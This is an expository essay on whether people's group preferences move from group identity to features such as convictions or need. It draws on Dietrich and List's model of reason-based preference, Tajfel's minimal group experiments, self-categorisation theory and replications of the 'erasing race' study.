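# Whether agents' group preferences shift from group identity to other features, and whether such shifts are moral drift

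## What does it mean for an agent's concern to move from one group line to another?

A group preference is a disposition to give more weight to the interests of some people or beings than to those of others because of what distinguishes them. For example, parents put their own children first, voters put compatriots before foreigners, and many donors give to members of their own church before they give to others. The dimension of distinction is the kind of difference the agent sorts by, such as ancestry, religion, party, conduct, need or sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain).

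Agents differ in which shared characteristics they use to decide whom to put first, if they use any. Brookings' *In defense of a reasonable patriotism*, a lecture by the political theorist William Galston, contrasts cosmopolitans, who give their primary allegiance to human beings as such, with particularists, who give it to a group of people with shared characteristics. One particularist puts co-religionists first, another an ethnic group, another fellow citizens.

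The same agent may also use different dimensions at different times. People often claim that concern in modern societies is moving away from group identity, meaning membership of a social group valued for its own sake, and towards other features, such as what people believe, how they behave and how badly off they are. Several distinct changes fit that description, and an example with four people helps distinguish them.

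An agent has the time and money to help one person this month, and four people need help. Ana belongs to the agent's ethnic group but does not share the agent's religious and political convictions. Bo shares those convictions but comes from another ethnic group. Di shares both the ethnicity and the convictions. Cy shares neither but needs help urgently, while the other three could wait.

### Scope, partiality and dimension

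Most research on the subject uses the image of a moral circle, the set of beings whose interests an agent or a society takes to matter morally. Membership usually comes in degrees. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) describes a questionnaire in which participants place people, animals, plants and parts of nature in one of four zones. The inner zone (3 points) holds those with the highest moral standing, whose welfare the participant feels obliged to ensure. The next two zones are for moderate concern (2 points) and minimal concern (1 point), and the outermost is for those with no moral standing (0 points). Participants tend to put family and friends at the centre, then members of their own groups, members of other groups, highly sentient animals, the environment, and finally less sentient animals and plants. They often place villains outside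 the circle, presumably because of their conduct, since villains are as human as the people nearer the centre.

An agent's concern can change in three separate ways:

- Scope is how far concern reaches, whatever dimension the agent uses.
- Partiality is the size of the difference in weight between those the agent favours and those she does not.
- Dimension is the kind of difference that decides who falls on which side.

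The table gives made-up weights for the four people. The agent starts out caring only about her own ethnic group, and each later row changes one thing about that starting point.

| | Ana | Bo | Cy | Di |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: ethnicity counts | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wider scope | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Weaker partiality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| New dimension: convictions count | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

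When scope widens, the agent begins to care about Bo and Cy, but the gap of 3 between insiders and outsiders remains, and ethnicity still determines who is an insider. When partiality weakens, the gap shrinks to 2 because the agent cares less about her own group, while her concern for Bo and Cy does not increase. When the dimension changes, the agent cares about as many of the four as before and the gap stays the same, but Bo replaces Ana. If the dimension had changed from ethnicity to need, she would have cared most about Cy.

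The changes often occur together. If the agent's concern for Bo and Cy rises from 0 to 1 while its concern for Ana and Di stays at 3, its scope widens and the gap narrows. Most people probably picture this when they hear that a moral circle has grown, but the agent still divides people by ethnicity.

A single score for the size of a moral circle can therefore miss a change of dimension. Crimston and colleagues measure overall expansiveness by adding up a participant's ratings. An agent who gives Ana 3 and Bo 1 would get the same total as an agent who gives Ana 1 and Bo 3, although their separate ratings would show the difference. *Moral circles*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, makes a similar point about shape. One person may care about every animal alive today and hardly at all about future beings, while another cares about humans of all periods and about no animals, and it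 makes little sense to ask which of them has the bigger circle. A circle can also have holes. Convergence Analysis imagines an animal advocate who cares about many animals but not about criminals, and suggests that this person's concern also depends on a further dimension, blameworthiness.

Partiality is easier to quantify. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange discusses someone who gives a long-term friend two units of happiness when she could have given a stranger five. If concern for the friend explains her choice, she counts a unit for the friend at least two and a half times as heavily as a unit for the stranger. Lange also considers someone who gives a stranger one unit rather than give an adversary three. If the agent comes to sort people by conviction and detests Ana's views, the agent may likewise care less about Ana than about a complete stranger.

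These descriptions should also specify the respect in which the agent is partial or impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial only in a certain respect and with regard to a certain group, when her actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose by them. The encyclopedia's example is a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, prefer them to all other children, and be impartial among the job candidates, where merit matters in a way it does not at home. Our agent might likewise ignore ethnicity when she hires but consider it when she gives to charity. Evidence that she has changed in one respect does not show that she has changed in the other.

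An agent who sorts by ethnicity helps Di, and so does an agent who sorts by conviction, so helping Di does not distinguish the two. Where nearly everyone of one ethnicity also holds one creed, most people are like either Di or Cy, and watching whom an agent helps among them will not reveal which feature she sorts by. An observer needs to see her choose between Ana and Bo.

People may also change the feature they say they favor without changing who benefits. The sociologist Tariq Modood gives the example of a company that prefers local applicants. Its policy does not mention race, but if the local population is mostly white, white applicants get most of the jobs.

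### By name, by relation and by feature

How an agent picks out the people she favours determines what counts as a change in her preference.

An agent may pick out the group she cares about by name ("the Chewa", a people of Malawi and Zambia), by their relation to her ("my people, whoever they are"), or by a general feature that anyone could have ("those who suffer"). If she is a Chewa woman living among poor Chewa farmers, all three descriptions may lead her to give the same gifts to the same households.

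Preferences that favour the same people can lead to different choices when circumstances change. Suppose a woman raised as Chewa learns at forty that a hospital sent her home with the wrong parents, and that she was born to a neighbouring people. If she favours the Chewa whether or not she is one of them, the news doesn't change her preference. If she favours her own people and defines them by descent, her concern should now go to the neighbours. If she favours those who suffer, the news gives her no reason to treat either people differently, though she would have a reason if the Chewa farmers grew rich.

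A preference by relation, such as "my country first", favours people according to their relation to the agent, so the favoured people can change while the preference stays the same. Someone who puts her own country first and emigrates may, after twenty years, put her new compatriots first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) allows that a patriot can move elsewhere and form a new patriotism. The same can happen with Ana and Bo. If the agent has always put "my people" first, and comes to regard fellow believers as her people where she once thought of her ethnic group, Bo replaces Ana without any change in that general preference.

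One way to mark the difference is logical. In a passage quoted in *Hare's Error*, the philosopher R. M. Hare holds that moral principles must be universalizable, meaning that they may not contain proper names or other terms for one particular thing (individual constants). A universal principle can still be very specific, because the opposite of specific is general, not universal. "Help the Chewa" fails the test because it names a particular group, while "help those who suffer" and "help those who suffer from river blindness and live more than a day's walk from a clinic" both pass. "Everyone should put their own people first" also passes because it names nobody, although it directs each agent to different people. Lange describes such permissions as indexed to the agent. For example, you may help your friend before a stranger, but that does not permit a third person to put your friend first.

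Patriotism shows how easily a preference based on relation can be mistaken for one based on features. In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, MacIntyre (1984) recalls that in the First World War Max Weber wanted people to support Germany because its cause was the cause of *Kultur*, while Émile Durkheim wanted them to support France because its cause was that of civilisation. MacIntyre argues that people who reason this way care first about the ideal, and that their reasons, if good, are reasons for anyone of any nationality. A patriot's loyalty is different, because only the French can be patriotic about France. The patriot values his country's merits as the merits of his own country, and does not value equal merits elsewhere in the same way.

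Simon Keller's argument, summarised in the encyclopedia's entry on patriotism, provides a test for such cases. If someone were loyal to her country only for its virtues, she would transfer her loyalty to a neighbouring country that turned out to have more of them, whereas a patriot would not. Similarly, if the agent favours Bo for his convictions, she should favour anyone who holds them, and stop favouring Bo if he gives them up.

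### Membership valued as such

The idea of a shift "from group identity to other features" is problematic because ethnicity is itself a feature. The encyclopedia's entry characterises a nation, in the ethnic sense, by common ancestry, history and a set of cultural traits, and these are facts about people just as their poverty or opinions are. An agent who stops favouring Ana and begins to favour Bo has exchanged one feature for another. If the claimed shift means anything more, it must be a change in why a feature counts.

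Kwame Anthony Appiah's 1990 essay "Racisms", quoted at length in the MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Extrinsic, Intrinsic & Cultural Racisms* (2014), distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic racism. Extrinsic racists treat races differently because they believe that race goes with morally relevant qualities such as honesty, courage or intelligence. Intrinsic racists prefer people of their own race simply because they share it, whatever qualities those people have. Appiah wrote about racism, but the distinction also applies to other group preferences, including harmless ones. Our agent may favour Ana simply because they share an ethnicity, or because she believes that people of that ethnicity are poorer than others or have suffered a wrong that someone ought to repair. In the second case, she treats ethnicity as a sign of some other feature.

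The claimed shift must therefore be from valuing membership for its own sake to valuing features for a further reason. This stricter definition excludes some apparent examples. A person can value a party or a church just as others value an ethnic group. If the agent helps Bo because he is on her side, and would keep helping him after he had quietly stopped believing, she has moved from one group identity to another. Cy is a better test because it is hard to see how anyone could care about urgent need as a form of membership.

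One can test which kind of reason an agent has by looking at how she responds to evidence. If she favours Ana's ethnic group because she believes it is poor, she should change her mind when she learns that the group is well off. The test is imperfect, because an agent who ignores the facts about Ana's group might value membership as such, or she might value something else and reason badly about it. Appiah observes that many racists keep their beliefs despite the evidence, and he treats this as a defect of judgement that can come from self-interest or ideology.

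### The three claims

The thesis that group preferences drift away from group identity combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others were true.

One claim is that the shift has a direction. People move both ways. For example, one agent leaves the politics of her ethnic community for a universal creed, while another loses his faith and returns to his grandparents' community. The shift has a direction only if moves from group membership towards other features outnumber moves back, in a stated population over a stated period. The best-known claim of direction is Peter Singer's thesis that the circle of altruism has widened from family and tribe towards all humanity, but it is about how far altruism extends, and it could be true even if the group lines inside the circle never moved.

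Another claim is that new lines replace old ones, rather than partiality simply fading. Suppose a survey shows less favouritism towards people like Ana than a generation ago. The agents may now give all four people a weight of 3, in which case partiality has gone. Or their weights may now match the bottom row of the table, where they favour Bo over Ana as much as they once favoured Ana over Bo. A survey with questions only about ethnicity would show the same decline in both cases.

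The same question can arise from a single encounter. Victor Klemperer, a scholar of Jewish descent who lived through the Nazi period in Dresden, wrote in his diary that a Nazi party member greeted him warmly, asked about his publications and shook his hand. A blog post on Big Think describes this as solidarity between academics, loyalty to "a different group, not no group". That is plausible, but the man had also once owed Klemperer a favour, which could explain his warmth.

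The remaining claim is that the change is moral drift, meaning a change in moral preferences that better reasons or better information do not explain. (Writers also use the word in rival senses.) Suppose the agent used to ignore fish because she doubted they could feel pain, and good evidence has since persuaded her that they can. Her concern has moved without drifting. But if she came to favour Bo over Ana only because she changed jobs and now eats lunch every day with people who think like Bo, her concern has drifted.

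Moral progress is a change in moral views or practice that is an improvement by some stated standard. A change can be both drift and progress, since drift concerns what explains the change and progress concerns whether it is for the better. For example, habit or good company can bring a person to a better view without her reasoning her way to it. Whether a change counts as progress also depends on the standard. If the agent turns from Ana to Cy, her change is an improvement under the impersonal morality MacIntyre describes, in which everyone counts equally. Under the rival account he describes, in which people learn their morality from a particular community and depend on that community to sustain it, she may have abandoned someone to whom she owed more.

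## How can someone come to favour different people without changing their deeper values?

Suppose the agent used to help Ana, who shares her ethnicity, and now helps Cy, who needs help urgently. Her values may have changed, or she may always have ranked urgent need above shared ethnicity but not taken Cy's need into account until recently.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, set out a formal model in which someone can come to favour different people without changing their deeper values. Standard rational choice theory treats an agent's preferences over fully described outcomes as fixed and does not explain where they come from. Dietrich and List instead fix how the agent ranks the properties that outcomes can have, and let the properties she focuses on vary.

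### Properties, salience and weighing

The model uses the following notation.

- X is the set of alternatives. In the example these are helping Ana, helping Bo, helping Cy and helping Di.
- P is the set of properties that could influence the agent. Each alternative either has a given property or lacks it. The example needs three: the person helped shares her ethnicity (E), shares her convictions (C), or needs help urgently (N).
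- M is the agent's motivational state, the set of properties that are motivationally salient to her. A property is motivationally salient if it actually plays a part in forming her preference at the time. ℳ is the set of all states that are psychologically possible for her.
- ≿ is her preference order, and she has one for each state M. "x ≿ y" means that she likes x at least as much as y.
- ≥ is her weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties against each other and stays the same in every state.

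Her preferences are property-based if a single weighing relation generates all of them by this rule:

A person in state M likes x at least as much as y if and only if they rank the set of properties in M that x has at least as high as the set of properties in M that y has.

The agent compares people only by their salient properties. When only ethnicity is salient, Ana and Di each count as {E}, while Bo and Cy count as the empty set. If need also becomes salient, Cy counts as {N}. Whether the agent then prefers Cy to Ana depends on whether she ranks {N} above {E}, and she had that ranking before Cy's need began to influence her.

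The weighing relation is the obvious candidate for the agent's "deeper values", but Dietrich and List leave open what it is. It may be only a disposition to prefer some combinations of properties to others, or a set of judgements about which combinations are better. They also offer another description of the same mathematics, in which the weighing relation is a preference over people as the agent sees them. Cy seen as an outsider and Cy seen as someone in urgent need are then two different objects of preference. On this description, the agent's perception of Cy changes while her real preferences stay the same. Dietrich and List think psychology may have to decide between the two descriptions.

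### What the axioms rule out

The definition of property-based preferences might look arbitrary, so Dietrich and List derive it from two simpler conditions.

Axiom 1 is that only salient properties motivate an agent. If x and y have the same salient properties in state M, the agent is indifferent between them in that state. So when only ethnicity is salient, the agent cannot prefer Bo to Cy, since neither shares her ethnicity.

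Under Axiom 2, when a state M grows into a larger state M′, the agent's preference between x and y stays the same if neither has any of the newly salient properties. For example, neither Ana nor Bo is in urgent need, so when need becomes salient, the agent's preference about which of those two to help first must stay the same.

Counterexamples to Axiom 2 are easy to imagine. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, discuss a diner who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Starting to consider whether dinner comes with Bordeaux makes him more sophisticated about food in general, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant, although neither restaurant serves wine. They answer that a further property, sophisticated food, became salient along with the wine. The agent in our example might likewise meet Cy, think about hardship in general, and warm to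 Bo because Bo once had a hard life. One could again answer that past hardship has become salient too. This may well be right, but it lets the analyst rescue the axiom whenever it seems to fail.

Dietrich and List's main theorem assumes that ℳ is intersection-closed, meaning that whenever two states are possible for the agent, the state containing just the properties they share is possible too. Under this assumption, her preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if they are property-based. Without this condition, which links the different states, Dietrich and List can construct an agent who obeys both axioms but ranks having the same property above having none in one state and below having none in another, which no single weighing relation allows.

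A stronger condition, Axiom 3, also covers newly salient properties that x and y both have. Bo and Di share the agent's convictions, so under Axiom 3 her preference between them cannot change when convictions become salient. But an ordinary believer might favour her own ethnic group among people in general and give ethnicity no weight among fellow believers. She would prefer Di to Bo while only ethnicity is salient, and treat them alike once she has their faith in mind. Dietrich and List defend only Axiom 2 as a general rule because it permits this change, which Axiom 3 rules out. They also show that if Axioms 1 and 3 both hold, and every subset of a possible state is also possible, then the weighing relation is separable, which means that the ranking of two sets of properties does not depend on what else is present.

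### A worked example with fixed weights

The simplest separable agent gives each property a number and adds up the numbers of the salient ones. Dietrich and List treat this as an important special case because it matches the common picture of weighing reasons for and against something. In the table below, a shared ethnicity is worth 3, shared convictions 2 and urgent need 4. These weights stay the same while the salient properties change.

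| Salient properties | Ana | Bo | Cy | Di | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ethnicity and convictions | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Convictions and need | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ethnicity and need | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

An agent who moves down the first three rows starts by favouring Ana and Di, then puts Di alone at the top, and finally puts Cy first and Ana last. The gap between the people she favours most and least goes from 3 to 5 to 4, so by the third row she is more partial than at the start, even though she has stopped sorting people by ethnicity. Distinguishing people along a new dimension therefore need not make an agent less partial. In the bottom row, where everything is salient, the gap is back to 3, but the lowest score is now 2 rather than 0, so her concern is wider in scope.

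The table also shows that a shift from Ana to Cy has different requirements from a shift from Ana to Bo, though the two look alike. Cy overtakes Ana as soon as need becomes salient, even if the agent still cares about ethnicity, because 4 is more than 3. But this agent values shared convictions less than shared ethnicity, so ethnicity has to lose its salience before she puts Bo first, and drawing her attention to more features is not enough.

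Her choices may even look incoherent. Suppose she considers ethnicity and convictions when comparing Ana with Bo, and chooses Ana by 3 to 2. Comparing Bo with Cy, she considers only convictions and chooses Bo by 2 to 0. Comparing Cy with Ana, she considers ethnicity and need, and chooses Cy by 4 to 3. Her choices form a cycle even though the weight she gives each feature stays the same. Dietrich and List note that such cycles can appear when each comparison makes different reasons salient.

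A preference order shows who comes first but not by how much, so the size of the gaps needs some care. Weights of 3, 2.5 and 4 would give the same order of people in every row, but the gap in the second row would be 5.5. The numbers mean more if the properties come in degrees, such as how close a person's ancestry is to the agent's or how badly off he is. For such properties, Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, prove a theorem that applies when at least three dimensions make a difference to the agent. Her values on all the dimensions then share one unit of measurement, so it makes sense to call one gap larger than another.

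In the model, preferences can shift towards group identity as well as away from it. Dietrich and List's political example, taken from work by Miller and Schofield, is a shift towards it. In 1960 income and class were strong predictors of how Americans voted, but by 2000 racial issues had become the dominant division, and several states had switched from Democratic to Republican or the other way. Dietrich and List read this as a change in which political dimensions were salient to voters, though they grant that parties may also have changed their positions. A shift in state totals also does not show that individual voters changed their minds.

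### A new fact, new weights or a new group

The agent's switch from Ana to Cy has at least three other possible explanations. The agent may have learned something, her weights may have changed, or she may have changed groups herself. All three predict the choice she just made, so telling them apart takes further observations.

An agent who has always cared about need may come to favour Cy after learning that Cy's need is urgent. On the standard view in rational choice theory, every change of preference comes from new information in this way. Dietrich and List think some changes have another source. They describe a man who gives up his racist preferences after bonding with a new neighbour of a different racial background, and they find it unsatisfactory to say that he has merely acquired information. But information could explain the change if he disliked people of that background because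 he thought them dishonest, since a year living next door to an honest one would be evidence against that belief. Their stronger example is a poor person who gradually becomes rich and stops caring about the features of a policy that bear on poverty, although she has forgotten nothing she knew about being poor.

The agent's beliefs before the switch are thus the most direct evidence. If she told a friend in March that Cy was in urgent need, then gave her money to Ana in April and to Cy in May, she did not switch because she learned of Cy's need. Such a record is better evidence than her answers at the time of the choice, because asking about Cy's need may make it salient. A charity's appeal likewise makes readers think about a famine, as well as telling them about it.

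Another clue is whether she switches back. Dietrich and List point out that a Bayesian learner, who updates her probabilities on each new piece of evidence, does not readmit possibilities she has ruled out, so many changes that come from learning are irreversible. Suppose our agent favours Cy after each visit to his hospital, Ana after each evening at her ethnic association, and Cy again after the next visit. Changes in salience easily explain this pattern. Learning could explain it only if she got new information each time or forgot much of what she had learned.

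She may also foresee her own changes. Dietrich and List give the example of a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. Our agent might set up a standing order to Cy before the association's annual dinner, because she knows that by the end of it she would give the money to Ana. If she expected only to learn new facts at the dinner, she would want to hear them before deciding.

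A change of weights is harder to detect. Suppose need was always salient to the agent, but its weight has risen from 2, less than that of shared ethnicity, to 4. She would have helped Ana before and would help Cy now, exactly as if need had only just become salient. Her earlier choices can distinguish the two cases if she made them with both properties in mind. If her weights have been constant, she should have helped Cy the first time she considered his need and Ana's ethnicity together. If she once said "Cy is desperate, but Ana is one of us" and helped Ana, and later weighed the same two considerations and helped Cy, a fixed weighing relation cannot explain both choices, so her deeper values have changed. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change a person's weighing relation as well as her motivating reasons.

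The agent may also have joined Cy's ethnic group, by marriage or by moving to where his people live, as economic models of changing identity allow. Her weights and the salient property are then unchanged, but "shares my ethnicity" is now true of Cy and false of Ana. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, distinguish caring about different properties in different contexts from caring throughout about the same relational property, which an option may have in one context and lack in another. In their example, a polite guest who never takes the last apple in the basket will take an apple when there are two and leave it when there is one. Her idea of politeness is the same on both occasions.

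An observer needs a fifth person to find out whether the agent has changed groups. Suppose Ed belongs to Cy's people and is well off. The agent will help Ed before Ana if she has joined that people and still favours people by ethnicity, but she will help Ana before Ed if need has become salient alongside her old ethnic loyalty. The two cases would also differ if Ana became poor. An agent moved by need should then give Ana at least as much weight as Cy, whereas one who has changed groups and looks only at ethnicity would still put Cy first.

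A person's choices don't always show whether her deeper values have changed. Dietrich and List consider an agent who always chooses the option closest to some ideal, where the ideal varies with the context. She may care about a single relational property, closeness to whatever the ideal is in that context, or she may care about closeness to different fixed points in different contexts. Someone who always favours the people most like herself, and who changes over the years, fits both descriptions. The two descriptions imply different motives, and may lead to different predictions about whom she will favour among people she has yet to meet.

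These distinctions matter for whether a change is moral drift. If the agent switches because she learned of Cy's need, better information explains the switch and she has not drifted. A change in salience may or may not be drift. Dietrich and List describe a kind of deliberation in which an agent asks which considerations really are reasons for her to act, and is motivated by different ones as a result. If she deliberated well in this way and so switched from ethnicity to need, better reasons explain the change. If Cy's need became salient only because the hospital is on her new route to work, she has drifted, even though her weights have not changed.

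### Does salience explain the change?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is sympathetic to the model but does not find it very new. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, he describes it as a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory with some added flexibility. That theory, which is standard in applied decision analysis, treats an option as a list of attributes and takes combinations of attributes to be the ultimate objects of preference. Someone choosing a flat might score each one by its rent, size and distance from work. The list of attributes stays fixed, whereas Dietrich and List let the properties that count vary with the situation, so rent may matter on one occasion and not on another.

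Schwarz's main complaint is that they give no informative account of what it takes for a property to be selected. Suppose a café serves coffee in red cups and peppermint tea in blue ones, and a customer takes the coffee because she likes the taste. An analyst who claims that the cup's colour was the only selected property would predict the same choice. The same problem arises with Ana if everyone in her ethnic group lives on the east side of the river and nobody else does, because "lives on the east side" then predicts the agent's choices just as well as "shares my ethnicity".

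Dietrich and List could reply that a property is selected when it is a reason for the agent's preference. But as Schwarz observes, selection could then no longer explain reasons, because it would itself be explained by them. It would also be unclear why attention matters, since an agent can attend to something that isn't a reason for her.

He also argues that the model covers only one of the two things people mean by a reason. Someone who carries an umbrella will give the rain as her reason, but she ultimately cares about staying warm and dry, and the rain makes the umbrella a good way to do so. Our agent may likewise give shared ethnicity as her reason for helping Ana, even though she only takes it as a sign of poverty. If she later stops mentioning ethnicity, she may only have revised her view of who is poor. The reasons people give for favouring someone can therefore change while the properties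 they ultimately care about, and the weights they give those properties, stay the same.

If the only evidence for salience is that the agent now favours Cy, then salience is only another name for that choice and doesn't explain it. Dietrich and List concede something close to this when they show that an analyst who may use any property, including "being this option in this context", can fit every possible pattern of choice. They therefore require the analyst to say in advance which properties could plausibly matter. They add an invariance constraint, which allows what is salient to differ between two contexts only if the contexts also differ in some feature, such as the background music or whether the agent is sober. To choose between explanations that fit equally well, they recommend evidence from outside the choices, such as what people say or how their brains respond to stimuli. They also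 prefer explanations that cite only properties that observably affect what the agent chooses. This partly solves the problem of the cups, because one can serve the coffee in a blue cup and see what the customer does. An observer could likewise look for a member of Ana's group who has moved across the river and see how the agent treats that person.

Within these limits, the three fixed weights in the worked example predict the results of 48 comparisons, one for each of six pairs of people in each of eight possible states. An experimenter who could control what was salient could check them all. Some results would count against the weights even if nobody knew what the agent had in mind. For example, Di has every property that Bo has and also shares the agent's ethnicity. If shared ethnicity has a positive weight, the agent can be indifferent between Di and Bo but can never strictly prefer Bo.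 If she does prefer him, a change in which of the three properties are salient can't explain it. Either sharing her ethnicity now counts against people, or the analyst has left out a property that matters to her.

The weak point is the independent evidence of salience. Dietrich and List mention three accounts of how a consideration comes to motivate someone, without committing to any. The person may only need to be able to tell the options that have a property from those that lack it. She may need to understand what the property is like, since a policy maker, for example, might know that an invasion means war without grasping what war involves. Or she may need to pay attention to the property when she decides. Axiom 1 is true almost by definition if salience means drawing the distinction or paying attention, but it is a substantive psychological hypothesis if salience means understanding.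 An agent who has read the figures on hunger for years, and helps Cy only after sitting with him for an afternoon, could always draw the distinction. We can't tell from her choices whether she lacked attention or understanding until then.

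## What makes one difference between people matter and another not?

The agent may turn from Ana to Cy because Cy's need has become salient to her, but this doesn't explain why his need became salient at that moment rather than something else about him. Dietrich and List leave that question to psychology. Psychologists have studied it by creating groups in the laboratory, or by changing who is on whose side, then recording whom people favour and whom they confuse with one another in memory.

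### Groups with nothing behind them

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) asked whether people discriminate merely because someone has divided them into groups. They chose conditions in which participants had no earlier hostility towards the other group and, in their view, nothing to gain personally from favouring their own.

In a well-known version of the experiment, participants say which abstract paintings they like, and the experimenter then tells each of them that they belong to, for example, the "Kandinsky group". FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, a teaching page on the experiment, explains that the assignment is really random and that participants do not know which group anyone else is in. Participants then divide money between anonymous people by choosing from a list of paired payoffs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a participant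 can give a member of their own group and a member of the other group 14 and 18 points, 12 and 12, or 9 and 3. Someone who wants the most for their own group will choose 14 and 18, and someone who wants fairness will choose 12 and 12. Only someone who wants their group to be ahead has a reason to choose 9 and 3, because it gives their group five points fewer than the first option.

Participants favoured their own group when they handed out real rewards and penalties, and some gave up absolute gains to increase its lead over the other group. Other researchers have since found favouritism in many similar experiments, including some in which the experimenter openly divided people at random.

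This experiment comes about as close as any can to showing people valuing group membership for its own sake, since hardly anyone thinks that admirers of Kandinsky deserve more money. However, Cikara points out in *Causes and Consequences of Coalitional Cognition* that each participant's own payment depended on what members of both groups allocated. Participants may have favoured fellow members because they expected the same in return. If so, even a meaningless label matters because people take it as a sign of who will cooperate with whom.

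Tajfel's participants also had only one difference to go by. A trivial difference is evidently enough to produce some favouritism, but the experiment cannot show which difference people will use when several are available, as they nearly always are.

### Two ways of dividing six people

Otten's (2016) review traces two influential theories, social identity theory and self-categorisation theory, to the minimal group experiments. According to self-categorisation theory, people tend to use whichever of several rival divisions has the highest meta-contrast ratio, which is the average difference between people in different categories divided by the average difference between people in the same category.

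Suppose the agent is at a village meeting with six people. Ana, Di and a newcomer, Fay, belong to her ethnic group, while Bo, Cy and Ed belong to another. Only Bo, Di and Ed share her religious convictions. The table gives made-up scores from 0 to 10 for how strongly each person supports two proposals, one to bring marriage under religious law and one to make the agent's language the language of the school.

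| | Ethnic group | Convictions | Marriage proposal | School proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Agent's | Other | 2 | 9 |
| Di | Agent's | Agent's | 8 | 8 |
| Fay | Agent's | Other | 3 | 7 |
| Bo | Other | Agent's | 9 | 2 |
| Cy | Other | Other | 1 | 1 |
| Ed | Other | Agent's | 7 | 3 |

The first topic at the meeting is marriage. If the agent divides people by conviction, nine pairs fall on opposite sides, and their scores differ by an average of 6 points (54 ÷ 9). The six pairs on the same side differ by an average of 1.33 points (8 ÷ 6). The ratio of the first average to the second is 4.5.

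If she divides the same people by ethnicity, the nine pairs on opposite sides differ by 34 points in total, an average of 3.78 per pair. The six pairs on the same side differ by 28 points, an average of 4.67. The ratio is 3.78 ÷ 4.67 = 0.81, so people of the same ethnicity disagree more, on average, than people of different ethnicities. According to the theory, the agent should group the people in the room as believers and unbelievers.

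When the meeting moves on to the school, the two ratios swap values. Dividing people by ethnicity now gives 4.5 and dividing them by conviction gives 0.81, although nobody has changed their mind.

This partly answers Schwarz's complaint that Dietrich and List give no informative account of how a property comes to matter. An observer can calculate the ratio before the agent chooses anyone, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. But the observer must first decide which differences to include. If both proposals are under consideration and the observer adds up the differences on each with equal weight, both divisions score 1.63, so the ratio does not predict one over the other.

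There is good evidence that people notice how a whole set of people divides into groups, not only how similar one person is to another. Cikara describes an experiment she ran with Lau and others, in which participants gave their positions on political issues and learned those of three strangers, A, B and C. A and B agreed with the participant equally often. When C's answers put the participant in a cluster with B, participants preferred B to A as an ally on a new issue and judged B more competent, moral and likeable. C's answers still influenced their choice of ally even when the experimenters labelled B a member of the other group.

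Similarity may still be the wrong thing to measure. Insko and colleagues, whom Cikara cites, separately varied group members' similarity, their physical closeness and whether they shared a common fate, meaning that the same events would help or harm them all. Only common fate predicted competitive aggression between groups. Cikara concludes that people look for signs of who can and will coordinate with whom, and that similarity is a rather poor sign.

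### Sorting by race and sorting by team

If people look for alliances, they should lose interest in a visible difference once it no longer helps them predict who is on whose side. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, tested this with race. Earlier research had suggested that people register a stranger's race, sex and age automatically in every situation.

Kurzban and colleagues doubted this for race on evolutionary grounds. Early humans travelled on foot and would almost never have met people from a population distant enough to look like another race, so natural selection could hardly have produced a mechanism for noticing race. They did need to keep track of alliances, which often changed. People may therefore notice race only because it predicts who sides with whom in many modern societies.

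The researchers showed students photographs of eight young men with sentences they had supposedly said, and explained that the men belonged to two basketball teams that had fought the season before. The students saw each of the 24 sentences for 8.5 seconds, did something else for a minute, and then took a surprise test in which they had to match every sentence to its speaker. People make many mistakes in this task, and the mistakes show how they sorted the speakers. Someone who sorted them by race will confuse a black speaker with another black speaker more often than with a white one.

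Each team had two black and two white players, so race did not predict team membership. In one condition, all the men wore the same colour, and participants could tell the teams apart only from what the men said. In the other, each team also had its own jersey colour. The researchers measured sorting with an effect size, r, where 0 means no sorting and 1 is the maximum.

With identical jerseys (55 participants), sorting by race was 0.67 and sorting by team 0.31. With coloured jerseys (52 participants), sorting by race fell to 0.49 and sorting by team rose to 0.79. When Kurzban and colleagues repeated the experiment with new photographs and 103 new participants, sorting by race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, which they could not distinguish from zero. When they used men and women in place of black and white men, sorting by sex barely moved, from 0.91 to 0.84, which suggests that the jerseys had not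 simply taken up all of the participants' attention.

These results were encouraging because less than four minutes had weakened a lifelong habit. Later attempts found a smaller effect. Johnson and Cesario tested 175 participants and found a fall in sorting by race that was not statistically significant. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, published their plan in advance and tested 463 Americans online. Sorting by race fell when the teams had different colours, but the effect size was 0.09, against 0.18 and 0.28 in the two original comparisons.

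FORRT's *Can race be erased?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as a success, which is fair as to the direction of the effect but hides the fact that it was between a third and a half of its original size. Woodley of Menie, Heeney and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the "Erasing Race" Effect in the United States*, pooled nine effects from five American studies, including these, and arrived at 0.137, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.085 to 0.188. (Their article also discusses contested claims about the biology of race, on which this figure has no bearing.)

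### The missing baseline

Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct…*, identifies a more basic problem with all these comparisons. Kurzban and colleagues wanted to know whether people sort less by race when teams cut across it. But the teams cut across race in both of their conditions, and participants could work out the teams in both, so the conditions differed only in the jerseys. Without a condition that had no teams, nobody could tell how much difference the teams made. Pietraszewski adds that the original study's correction for chance errors was faulty, which makes its exact figures unreliable.

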